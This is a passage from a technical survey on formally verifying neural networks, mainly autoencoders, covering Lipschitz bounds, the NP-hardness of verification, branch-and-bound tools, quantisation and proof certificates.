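A cruder bound avoids these problems. The entries of every code are nonnegative and add up to 1, so no two codes are more than √2 apart. Setting κ = √2 therefore gives a bound that holds for every record, inside or outside the intervals. On satimage-2, which has 36 features, the second term is then about 0.25. Any record that differs from g(c₀) by more than 0.25 per feature on average has a proven minimum error above zero.

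The same calculation may explain why accuracy fell. Any two outputs of that decoder are at most about 1.5 apart in L2 distance. If two normal records are further apart than that, the detector cannot reconstruct both exactly, and their errors may look like those of anomalies.

The program clips new records to the range of the training data, so the proven error applies to the clipped record, and a value far beyond the range counts only as a value at the edge. The learned intervals are also wide, which leaves little room between the end of an interval and the edge of the range. In the units that Diop and Plantevit examined, the intervals covered 70 percent of a feature's range on average, almost the same as the 69 percent at which training starts.

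### Lipschitz networks in 2026

Most research on Lipschitz networks still concerns classifiers, where the guarantee comes from the gap between the two highest class scores. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary classifier had a gap of 10.2 on a small colour photograph, but a change with an L2 norm of about 0.07 closed it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

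The survey groups the construction methods by where they enforce the limit on sensitivity. A training penalty pushes the weights towards the limit but may not reach it. A formula inside each layer can convert unrestricted parameters into weights that always satisfy the limit. Spectral normalisation and Björck orthonormalisation belong to this second group, provided the program computes them accurately enough. A third method restricts the optimiser to weight matrices that satisfy the limit.

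Researchers don't yet know how much a Lipschitz limit reduces the reconstruction accuracy an autoencoder can achieve in principle. They have proved that some networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate every function with that constant, but only for functions with a single output. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as autoencoders. If reconstructions get worse under the constraint, the cause could be the limit on L itself, the particular layers, or the training.

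Recent work has extended the approach to networks that label every pixel of a medical image and have outputs about as large as an autoencoder's. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, are harder to handle because they multiply the input by weights that also depend on the input, so their sensitivity has no upper limit over all inputs. Designers have built modified versions with a finite maximum sensitivity, but according to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

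## How network size limits verification

A Lipschitz bound takes little computation even for a large network, but it can be far above the true worst case. A verifier has to search the network's affine pieces to find the exact worst case, and each additional ReLU can double their number. The exact results for autoencoders described so far are for networks with at most 200 ReLUs, while relaxed methods have handled networks with more than 24,000.

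### Why exact verification is NP-complete

The general verification problem is to decide, given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether any input that satisfies the constraints produces an output that also satisfies them. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

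The verification question is in NP because an activation pattern can serve as a certificate. The pattern fixes the state of every ReLU, leaving only linear constraints, which linear programming can check in polynomial time.

To show that the question is as hard as anything in NP, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. A simple version of the translation uses a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. For the clause above, the network computes

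1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

With inputs of 0 and 1, the result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. But the inputs are real numbers, so a could also be ½. The network therefore computes a second quantity for each variable,

max(0, 2a − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2a),

which equals 1 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes all these outputs equal to 1 if and only if the clauses have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too, even if it accepted only networks with one hidden layer.

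Verification is still hard when the latent code is short. Let S be the sum of all the outputs above, for n variables and m clauses. If the clauses have a solution, S can reach n + m, and otherwise it is at most n + m − 1. An autoencoder can store S − a in a latent code of one number, where a is the first input, then return a − S as its reconstruction of a and 0 for every other input. Its error is then S in the first coordinate and at most 1 in the others, so checking whether the error can exceed n + m − ½ also determines whether the clauses have a solution.

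NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. Still, it suggests why upper bounds on the error take more computation than counterexamples. Anyone can confirm that an input has a large error by running the network once, but there is no known general way to give an equally short proof that no such input exists.

### Undecided ReLUs

Only undecided ReLUs, which are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others, add to the search. For a neuron in the first hidden layer with weights w and constant b, the weighted sum over an L∞ ball of radius ε around x* covers the range

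w·x* + b ± ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

A ReLU is undecided if its weighted sum can be either positive or negative when each input changes by up to ε. In the network with h = max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5x₂), the weighted sum at (0.5, 0) is 1 and the absolute weights add up to 2.5. The sum therefore ranges from 1 − 2.5ε to 1 + 2.5ε, so the ReLU is undecided only when ε exceeds 0.4. At any smaller radius, the whole network is affine over the allowed inputs, so a verifier doesn't need to search through combinations of ReLU states.

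Increasing the radius can add undecided ReLUs but never removes any. More input dimensions also tend to add them, because each input adds a term to the range of a neuron's weighted sum. If a neuron has n equal weights and its weight vector has an L2 length of 1, the absolute weights add up to √n. With ε = 0.1, the weighted sum can then move by up to 0.59 for 35 inputs and up to 2.8 for the 784 pixels of a digit image.

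The input dimension also limits how many combinations of ReLU states can occur. With 200 ReLUs in one hidden layer, a two-dimensional input space has at most 20,101 regions, each with its own combination of states. In 35 dimensions, the limit is roughly 10³⁹.

Depth adds undecided ReLUs because later layers receive values that already vary. It also makes it harder to determine whether a ReLU is always active or always inactive. Suppose two neurons in the first layer both return x + 1 for x between −0.5 and 0.5, and a neuron in the second layer subtracts one from the other and adds 0.3. Its weighted sum is always 0.3, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.7 to 1.3. The verifier therefore treats this always-active ReLU as undecided until a tighter bound rules out negative inputs.

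The number of parameters matters much less than the number of undecided ReLUs. A linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but no ReLUs, so a short formula for each output gives its worst-case error over a box. Training can also change the number of undecided ReLUs without changing the network's size. The fctdist penalty, which cut average running times by up to a factor of 21, probably worked partly this way.

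Reconstruction queries also require more checks at the output. The error in each pixel can exceed t in either direction, so verifying an autoencoder for 28 × 28 images involves 1,568 checks. A digit classifier needs only nine, which compare the correct label's score with each of the others. The work grows in proportion to the number of checks, which a verifier can run in parallel, whereas each undecided ReLU can double the work.

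### Counting the linear programs

The 2,240 linear programs that would give the exact worst-case error of a 2020 autoencoder, as mentioned earlier, are the product of 32 activation patterns, 35 outputs and two error directions:

32 × 35 × 2 = 2,240.

This result is calculated from the architecture. Böing and colleagues did not publish it. If each program takes 0.01 seconds, as Tran and colleagues assumed in their estimate, the programs take 22 seconds in total.

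The same calculation shows how quickly enumeration becomes impossible. The table keeps the 35 outputs and changes only the number of undecided ReLUs.

| Undecided ReLUs | Possible patterns | Linear programs | Time at 0.01 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 2,240 | 22 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 71,680 | 12 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 73 million | 8.5 days |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 7.7 × 10¹³ | 24,000 years |
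| 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁶² | about 10⁵² years |

Böing verified autoencoders with up to 200 ReLUs in minutes. He estimated that each had at most a few hundred affine pieces around the noise-free sine curve. If he counted the pieces by sampling, as he did in a smaller experiment, he may have missed small ones, but the true number must still have been far below the roughly 10⁶⁰ on/off patterns possible for 200 ReLUs.

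### Patterns that no input can produce

Many activation patterns are impossible. For example, if two ReLUs receive the same input with weights w and −w, they can never both be active. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (2022), Böing, Howar and colleagues tried to find all the possible patterns before verifying anything.

Dynamic symbolic execution, a method from software analysis, runs a program with symbols in place of numbers and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. A ReLU network becomes a program with one "if" for each ReLU, so every path is an activation pattern. The method works through the network one layer at a time. If no input can produce some combination of ReLU states in the first layer, the method discards that combination and all its continuations in later layers.

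The paper reports tests on two networks, one with 19 ReLUs and one with 38, using a server with 72 processors. It doesn't call the networks autoencoders, but Böing's thesis does.

| Task | ReLUs | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| List every pattern, then check each one | 19 | Unfinished after 5 days |
| Check layer by layer | 19 | 5 hours |
| Check layer by layer, in parallel | 19 | 50 minutes |
| Check layer by layer, in parallel | 38 | 15 hours |
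| Verify one property on the possible patterns, in parallel | 38 | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| Verify the same property with MathSAT | 38 | 43 minutes |
| Verify the same property with Z3 | 38 | 5.9 days |

The SMT solvers MathSAT and Z3 checked the network in one piece. Compared with Z3, the 15 hours of preparation save time even if only one property is checked. Compared with MathSAT, it takes 24 properties to make up the 15 hours, so four worst-case searches of seven queries each would be enough. But these are elapsed times, and part of the gain comes from running on many processors. If MathSAT used only one processor, it may have needed less computation in total.

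The share of about 1 percent mentioned earlier comes from this study, but Böing and colleagues give no count for each network. The share cannot be that high for the larger network, which has 38 ReLUs. One percent would leave 2.7 billion patterns, and verifying a property on all of them in 5 minutes 25 seconds would require more than 100,000 checks per second on each processor. The true share for this network is probably far lower.

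Even ruling out 99 percent of the patterns does little for a large network, because each ReLU doubles their number and the reduction saves only about as much as removing seven ReLUs. The method becomes useful for larger networks only if the share of patterns that are possible keeps falling as the networks grow, which would fit the result for 38 ReLUs.

### The sizes of verified autoencoders

The table lists the main cases for autoencoders and closely related models. A dash means the figure is unknown, and the last column includes the hardware where known.

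| Work | Network size | Input dimension | Property | Method | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUGA, 2020 | 5 ReLUs | 35 | Worst-case error | Z3, exact | Up to 75 minutes per search |
| Böing, sine curves | 100–200 ReLUs | 30 | Worst-case error and robustness radius | Marabou, exact | Minutes on average |
| Böing, five public datasets | 55 ReLUs | 65–84 | Worst-case error and robustness radius | Marabou, exact | Time limit of 300 seconds |
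| Böing and colleagues, 2022 | 38 ReLUs | – | Condition on the outputs | MathSAT, exact | 43 minutes, 72-processor server |
| Ledda and colleagues, 2025 | 36 ReLUs | 100 | Prediction error | Mixed-integer programming, exact in principle | 0.26 to 4.14 seconds |
| Pal and Johnson, 2022 | Five layers | 100 | Deviation caused by one spike | Star sets | – |
| Dathathri and colleagues, 2020 | About 10,000 activations | Latent code, probably 8 | Squared error of the decoder | Semidefinite program, relaxed | Under 7 hours, one P100 graphics processor |
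| Ladner and Althoff, 2026 | 24,576 ReLUs | 768 | Worst-case error | Enclosure of the outputs, relaxed | – |

Relaxed methods have handled much larger networks than exact methods. The semidefinite method handled about 50 times as many activations as Böing's largest network had ReLUs, and Ladner and Althoff's network is larger still. Böing writes that the Z3 version of QUGA could not handle standard image datasets such as MNIST. There still appears to be no published exact worst-case error for an image autoencoder.

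The choice of solver also affects verification time, as Böing's switch from Z3 to Marabou suggested. On the network with 38 ReLUs, Z3 took about 200 times as long as MathSAT to settle the same property.

The table leaves out the anomaly detector DEAN, because the solver verifies its small submodels separately.

### Branch and bound

Solvers built for neural networks improved on Z3 by using the network's structure, and Böing describes three of them. Planet adds a linear approximation of the whole network to the SAT search. Reluplex builds the ReLUs into the linear program and splits one into two cases only if it cannot satisfy the constraints by adjusting the current solution. Marabou, which builds on Reluplex, also tightens the bounds on each neuron and has rules for choosing which ReLU to split next.

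The leading tools now rely mainly on bounds. They use branch and bound, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe in four steps:

1. A fast relaxation calculates a margin, the smallest amount by which the property is sure to hold. If the margin is positive, the proof is complete.
2. If the margin is negative, the tool chooses an undecided ReLU and splits the problem in two, one part where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive.
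3. The relaxation runs on each part. The chosen ReLU is now linear, so the margin usually rises.
4. The tool keeps splitting until every part has a positive margin, or until it finds a counterexample.

The relaxation is usually linear bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper linear function for each neuron through the layers. The method needs only matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many parts at once.

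For the two-input network with h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and output (2h, −2h), one ReLU split is enough to prove that the error never exceeds 1.2 on the box where x₁ runs from −1 to 0 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5. The true maximum error is 1, but the triangle relaxation only bounds it by 1.5. The tool therefore starts with a margin of 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which is inconclusive, and splits the ReLU. On the inactive side, the output is (0, 0) and the error is at most 1.

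On the active side, one of the four errors to bound is x₂ − 2x₁, which reaches 2.5 if x₁ and x₂ can be anywhere in the box. That is worse than the bound before the split, so the tool also has to use the constraint x₁ ≥ x₂, which holds on this side. Adding 2(x₁ − x₂), which is never negative there, gives an upper bound of −x₂, which is at most 0.5. The other three errors are at most 1, so both sides have a margin of at least 0.2 and the proof is complete. The β in α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, stands for multipliers like the 2 in this calculation.

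The number of parts in branch and bound can still grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs, though in practice a positive margin often ends a branch early. Ren and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers, with 100 problems per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, on a machine with eight processor cores. The tree size is the number of problems and subproblems the tool examined, apparently averaged.

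| Classifier | ReLUs | Tree size | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two hidden layers | 512 | 163 | 93 of 100 |
| Digits, four hidden layers | 1,024 | 2,535 | 53 of 100 |
| Colour photographs, convolutional | 6,244 | 877 | 71 of 100 |

Doubling the number of layers and ReLUs in the digit classifier made the search tree about 16 times as large. The convolutional network was the largest, with six times as many ReLUs as the deeper digit classifier, but its tree was only a third the size. Differences in radius and training may explain part of this, so the figures do not isolate the effect of depth.

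### Tools in 2025 and 2026

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives the most comparable results because all tools solve the same problems on similar hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The teams chose their tools' settings before the final test problems became public. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe the same rule for the previous year in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. In 2026 the tools' developers again supplied the settings, and Ladner and colleagues say the organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines.

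These rules prevent teams from tuning their tools to the exact test problems, but teams can still prepare for the kinds of networks and properties in the benchmarks. A high rank therefore does not guarantee good performance on an autoencoder. It is unclear whether the 2025 or 2026 benchmarks included an autoencoder or a generative decoder. The autoencoder results in the table above come from separate papers, with different time limits and machines.

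Le and colleagues estimate that the best tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, but a tool may prove some properties of a network that size and leave many others undecided. In tests by Ren and colleagues, α,β-CROWN left 47 of 100 problems unsettled on a digit classifier with only 1,024 ReLUs. The timeouts of NNV's exact star method, described earlier, occurred on networks with only 300 ReLUs. The largest autoencoders with published Marabou results appear to be Böing's, with 200 ReLUs.

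An image autoencoder would probably be harder to verify than a classifier with the same hidden layers. It has many more error directions to bound, and the relaxation must track the input as well as the output because reconstruction error depends on both. But proofs may still succeed in small regions where few ReLUs are undecided. Without published tests of branch and bound on ordinary image autoencoders, any size limit for them is a guess.

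### Repeating a query in a bisection

A bisection repeats nearly the same query several times, changing only the error threshold t or the radius ε. Most of these queries don't need an exact solver. QUGA made seven queries in the earlier search for the two-input network's worst-case error over the square from −1 to 1. An attack that found the input (1, −1), where the error is 3, would have answered all four satisfiable queries. The triangle relaxation proves that the error never exceeds 3, which answers the other three.

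On the smaller box from the branch-and-bound example, an attack can find an error of 1 and the relaxation proves a bound of 1.5, so an exact solver is needed only to search between those values. With a search accuracy of 0.1, this takes two queries.

A cascade runs fast verification methods before slow ones. Maleki and Adibi tested one on digit classifiers in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026). Their cascade starts with a linear programming verifier and passes an image to a slower semidefinite verifier only if the first proof fails. Either proof is enough because both methods are sound. In one experiment, the cascade cut the total time from 156 to 72 minutes and raised the share of images proved robust from 22 percent with the semidefinite verifier alone to 36 percent. At most 48 percent of the images could be robust.

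The semidefinite relaxation is tighter, so in theory the linear method should verify no additional images. In practice, the slower semidefinite solver often failed to converge. The linear method verified 14 percent of the images, which suggests that the two methods succeeded on largely different ones. Maleki and Adibi report reductions in running time of up to about 90 percent across their experiments. They ran one query per image, so the savings could differ in a bisection. The savings should be largest when t or ε is far from the value the bisection is looking for, because even a loose bound is enough there.

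Combining exact solvers can also help. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* compares leading verifiers and finds that they complement each other. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN had similar overall results on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems that the other could not.

Ren and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each query. Along a branch of the search tree, the margin usually rises with every split until it becomes positive. They call the depth at which this happens the verdict boundary. Ordinary branch and bound runs the relaxation after every split until it reaches that depth. Their method estimates the boundary's depth from the margins already calculated, splits several ReLUs at once to jump there, and then corrects the estimate.

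This method took 17 to 29 percent less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. It saved at most 44.7 percent, and in the worst case it took 16.7 percent longer because overshooting the boundary creates extra work. A simpler version that doubles the length of each jump saved only about 4 percent. In a bisection of seven queries, saving 20 percent on each reduces the total time by less than one and a half queries.

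The same kind of estimate could reduce the number of queries needed to find a robustness radius. In the one-ReLU example with δ = 0.2, the output moves by up to 0.25 at ε = 0.1 and by up to 0.125 at ε = 0.05. A straight line through these two values reaches 0.2 at ε = 0.08, which is the exact radius. Bisection needed four queries and gave a less precise answer. In a larger network, the line would give only an estimate, and the verifier would still have to prove robustness at that radius.

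A verifier can also reuse work from one query in the next. *Order Leading Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification* (2025), a tutorial at the software engineering conference ASE 2025, applies branch and bound to this kind of incremental verification. The method ranks the subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample and examines the most likely ones first.

Reuse is especially simple in a search for the worst-case error. If the error in one part of the tree is at most 1.1, that part needs no further work for any t of 1.1 or more. Lowering t requires more work only on the parts whose bounds are above the new value. The search can therefore use one tree throughout, and the largest bound among the tree's unsplit parts is always a valid upper bound on the worst-case error.

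Less of the earlier work can be reused when the radius ε changes. If the tool has proved a part at one radius, that proof holds at every smaller radius, but a larger radius changes the bounds everywhere and may leave more ReLUs undecided. The tool can start from the old splits and recalculate the bounds. A list of possible activation patterns for the whole network does not depend on t or ε, so it needs no recalculation.

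## What a proven bound does and does not guarantee

For the short sine wave, QUGA reported a worst-case error of 0.297 with a search accuracy of 0.025. Adding the two gives a proven upper bound of 0.322 on the reconstruction error of one particular trained network, for every input in one particular 35-dimensional box.

### From one norm to another

The theorem limits the L∞ error, so no reading in the output can be off by more than 0.322. Limits on other error measures follow from assuming that all 35 readings are off by that much at once:

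| Error measure | Limit if each of N readings is off by at most w | N = 35, w = 0.322 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 error | Nw | 11.27 |
| L2 error | √N · w | 1.91 |
| Mean absolute error | w | 0.322 |
| Mean squared error | w² | 0.104 |

An upper bound must be rounded up. Here √35 × 0.322 is just under 1.905, which proves that the L2 error is at most 1.91, but not that it is at most 1.90. The true L2 maximum is probably well below both numbers. Böing notes that a search based on the L∞ distance finds inputs with a large error at a single reading, and the other 34 readings may have much smaller errors.

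Converting a bound on mean squared error back into a bound on L∞ error gives a much looser limit. If the mean squared error is m, one of the N readings can be off by √(Nm) when all the others are exact. A mean squared error of 0.104 therefore gives an L∞ limit of 1.91, almost six times the original 0.322. The limit gets looser as the number of coordinates grows. For an image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 allows an error of 2.8 in one pixel, so it does not restrict the error in any single pixel. This calculation also assumes that the limit of 0.01 holds for every image, which an average over a test set does not show.

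A proof for a region also holds for any region inside it. If the box extends 0.2 to either side of the clean curve, a proof for the box therefore covers the L2 ball of radius 0.2 around that curve. A proof for the ball would not cover the whole box, because the box's corners are at an L2 distance of 1.18 from the centre.

### Which inputs the box contains

The proof bounds the error only inside the box the user chooses. If the user also knows a Lipschitz constant L for the network under the L∞ norm, the error at a distance d from the box is at most 0.322 + (1 + L)d. Without such a constant, the theorem gives no limit on the error even just outside the box.

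A box around a curve leaves out some ordinary inputs. For example, a clean sine wave might have an amplitude of 1 and 35 readings per cycle. Starting the recording one reading late changes the values by up to 0.18, and the wave stays in the box. Starting two readings late changes them by up to 0.36, and the wave falls outside the box even though it is still the same clean sine wave.

The box also contains inputs that would almost never occur by chance. The worst inputs usually lie at corners, where every reading is off by the full 0.2. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, a window in which every reading is off by at least 0.1 occurs about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ draws. The bound is therefore very conservative for random noise, but this is justified if an attacker chooses the disturbance or a fault affects all the readings together.

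A better region can sometimes fix the problem with shifts. Shifting a sine wave by an angle φ gives

sin(θ + φ) = cos φ · sin θ + sin φ · cos θ.

The solver can therefore look for inputs of the form xᵢ = a sin θᵢ + b cos θᵢ + nᵢ, where a and b lie in fixed ranges and each nᵢ is between −0.2 and 0.2. For shifts of up to four readings, a runs from 0.75 to 1 and b from −0.66 to 0.66. These constraints are linear, so QUGA can use them, and they add only two variables, a and b, besides the noise terms.

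Few real changes can be described by such a convenient formula. Böing gives the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. A complete proof would require describing every possible stop sign and every disturbance of its image, and he points out that anyone with such a description would probably not need a neural network.

The theorem also does not distinguish normal inputs from abnormal ones. If a broken sensor replays an old recording of a perfect sine wave, its signal lies in the middle of the box and the proof guarantees a low error for it too, so an anomaly detector with a threshold above 0.322 would provably fail to raise an alarm.

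The theorem also cannot prove that the autoencoder removes noise, because no upper bound on the worst-case error can. It guarantees only that the output is within 0.322 + 0.2 = 0.522 of the clean curve.

### Loose bounds and other reference inputs

A network that always returned zeros would have an error of at most 1.2 on this box. The bound of 0.322 is informative because it rules out errors that large. A relaxed method might have returned a bound of 5 for the same network. That bound would be correct but useless, and the user could not tell whether the network or the relaxation made it so high. QUGA avoids this ambiguity because it also proves that the worst-case error is at least 0.272.

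Each robustness radius likewise applies only to a single reference input. In the earlier one-ReLU example, the radius was 0.48 at one point and 0.08 at another, so using the first radius at the second point would overstate the guarantee sixfold.

A weaker guarantee does carry over to nearby points. Suppose a network is ε-δ robust at x*, and x′ is at distance d < ε from x*. Every input within ε − d of x′ is within ε of x*, so its output is within δ of f(x*). The output f(x′) is also within δ of f(x*), so the two outputs are within 2δ of each other. Böing's sine-curve denoiser, for example, has a radius of 0.288 and a tolerance of 0.1. For an input 0.1 away from the clean curve, a change of up to 0.188 changes the output by at most 0.2. This no longer proves denoising, because the tolerance of 0.2 is larger than the radius of 0.188.

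### Rounding

The theorem applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but computers run a finite-precision version of it. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, treat the real-valued network, its 32-bit floating-point version and its low-precision integer version as three different functions. A property of one may not hold for the others.

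A network's output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds up the terms, because floating-point arithmetic rounds. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps 24 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, and subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and adding 1 last gives 1. Henzinger and colleagues report that other researchers used such differences to find inputs that fooled a floating-point classifier, even though a verifier had proved its real-valued version robust.

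Verifiers that use floating-point numbers have the same weakness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a 2025 benchmark that tests for floating-point errors, on which 3 percent of the tools' verdicts were wrong. They also cite the 2025 verification competition, where the same query could give different results on different hardware. Some rounding problems are visible, such as the failed runs on Böing's networks with L2 penalties, but a wrong "proved" verdict looks the same as a correct one.

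Ordinary rounding is a minor concern for the sine-wave theorem. Z3 solves linear constraints with exact fractions, so it adds no rounding error of its own. The reported 0.297 appears to be 19/64, in which case the final search interval probably ended at 20/64, or 0.3125, which is more than 0.009 below the stated bound. A single 32-bit rounding error near 1 is about 0.00000006, and a network with five hidden neurons makes too few of these errors to exceed that margin unless its weights are enormous.

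### Quantisation

Quantisation is a much coarser form of rounding. It stores weights and intermediate values as integers of a few bits, often eight, so that the network runs faster and uses less energy on small devices. If four of those bits come after the binary point, neighbouring values are 1/16 apart.

A quantized network can match the real-valued network's verdict at one precision and fail to match it at a higher one. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, point out that 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. Suppose a property requires this value to be at most 0.3. The real-valued network violates it, as do the versions with one and three digits, but the version with two satisfies it.

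In 2020 they measured how often this matters, using a digit classifier with 890 neurons. They checked whether small changes to an image could alter its classification, once for the real-valued network and once for each quantised version. On the 244 images for which every check finished, the verdicts differed as follows:

| Bits | Real-valued network robust, quantised network not | Quantised network robust, real-valued network not |
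|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Much of the 6-bit figure is probably due to the network's drop in accuracy on undisturbed images, from 94.7 percent before quantisation to 73.4 percent. At 8 bits the accuracy was 92.2 percent, but the real-valued proof was still wrong for about one image in 35.

Another experiment by Giacobbe and colleagues is closer to an autoencoder because the network predicts a number, a student's mathematics score. They computed the largest possible difference in predicted scores between two students who are identical except for gender. It was 15 points for the 10-bit network and 22 points for the 6-bit network. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 percent throughout, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the change.

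Verifying the quantised network directly is possible but slow. On the digit classifier, the median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost nine hours at 10 bits. Linear programming is little help because a quantised ReLU is a step function whose number of steps doubles with every added bit, whereas a real-valued ReLU has only two straight pieces. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the general problem, with properties stated in terms of bits, is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP. They also made the solver up to a thousand times faster on their benchmarks, so verification can still improve on particular networks despite the hardness result.

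A bound on reconstruction error may be easier to adapt to quantisation than a guarantee about a classifier's label, because a known amount of rounding error can be added to the bound, whereas a label either changes or stays the same. If the quantised output differs from the real-valued one by at most q throughout the box, the triangle inequality gives a new bound of 0.322 + q.

For the two-input network with h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and output (2h, −2h), q is easy to find. Rounding each input to the nearest sixteenth changes it by at most 1/32, so x₁ − x₂ changes by at most 1/16 and each output by at most 1/8. The weights are whole numbers and need no rounding. The bound on the square from −1 to 1 therefore rises from 3 to 3.125. In a deep network, rounding errors build up from layer to layer, and finding a useful q may require a separate verifier.

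### Certificates that others can check

When a solver reports that no counterexample exists, the user normally has to trust it. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues made the solver Marabou return a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

The certificate relies on Farkas' lemma. If a list of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, and the checker needs only the weights. For example, suppose the claim is that the two-input network's error never exceeds 3.25 on the square. In the active case, the claim fails if x₁ − 2x₂ > 3.25. On the square, x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1. Adding the first limit once and the second twice gives x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 3, which contradicts x₁ − 2x₂ > 3.25. The weights 1 and 2 prove that this violation is impossible, and checking them takes two multiplications and an addition.

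A whole certificate is a tree in which each branching point splits one ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf holds the weights for one contradiction. The checker confirms that the splits cover both cases and that the weights at every leaf yield a contradiction. It can use exact fractions even if the solver used floating-point numbers.

In tests on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, producing certificates added 5.7 percent to the running time on average, and checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the original query. The proof tree can still grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so certificates do not help with large networks. A search for the worst-case error needs only one certificate, for the smallest threshold it proved the error cannot exceed.

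Users must still trust the checker and the formula. For example, a certificate for the misprinted formula in the 2020 QUGA paper would be valid but would apply to the wrong network. Similarly, a certificate for the real-valued network does not cover the quantised one.

### Every retrained network needs its own proof

Networks trained in the same way can have very different robustness radii, so a proof for one does not apply to another. Böing's sine-curve denoisers varied in this way. Le and Cao have since studied this variation in more detail, but only for classifiers.

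Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the random seed differed. Training stopped once accuracy reached 99.4 percent on the digits or 84 percent on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image, and counted the images for which it proved that no change within an L∞ radius ε could alter the label. They also split the 100 images into halves to see whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other.

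| Data | Radius ε | Average share proved | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

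The digit networks had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but the share the verifier could prove varied widely, partly because it falls steeply as the radius grows. Between 0.006 and 0.008, each increase of 0.001 lowers the average share by about 30 points, so a spread of 29 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the radius a network can tolerate, or a seventh of 0.007.

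The Mars results are less clear. With 100 images, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points if each proof succeeded or failed independently. The observed spread was only slightly larger than this at most of the radii tested, which may also explain the weak correlations between halves. The counts also don't distinguish images on which the verifier ran out of time from images on which the network is fragile.

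Le and Cao compare these spreads with 11 papers on improving certified robustness. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points. A comparison based on one network per method is weak evidence, but the spreads do not show that the papers' improvements were due to luck, because the papers used other networks and training methods.

One response is to train ten networks from different seeds and keep the one with the best proofs. Le and Cao reject this because it tunes the seed on the test data, and the chosen network may do no better on new images. Their objection applies to predictions about new images, but the proofs already found still hold for that network, however the user chose it.

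### Why a limited claim is still useful

The sine-wave theorem has an explicit region and norm, so other people can check it and know when it applies. A single input in the box with an error above 0.322 would refute it. At run time, a system can use 70 comparisons to check whether a new window lies in the box, and switch to a safer mode if it does not.

An average test error does not bound the error on a particular unseen input. At best, testing can show how often large errors occur. If 1,000 independent new windows all have errors of at most 0.322, then with 95 percent confidence, no more than 0.3 percent of windows from the same source have larger errors. This result includes windows outside the box, which the theorem does not cover. But it holds only while the source stays the same, and it does not limit how large the remaining errors can be.

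A user who has both the input and the output can calculate the error of that one reconstruction by subtraction, without either guarantee. The proof is useful to someone who has to know the error limit in advance, such as the designer of a controller that will act on the output, and to a receiver who gets only the latent code.
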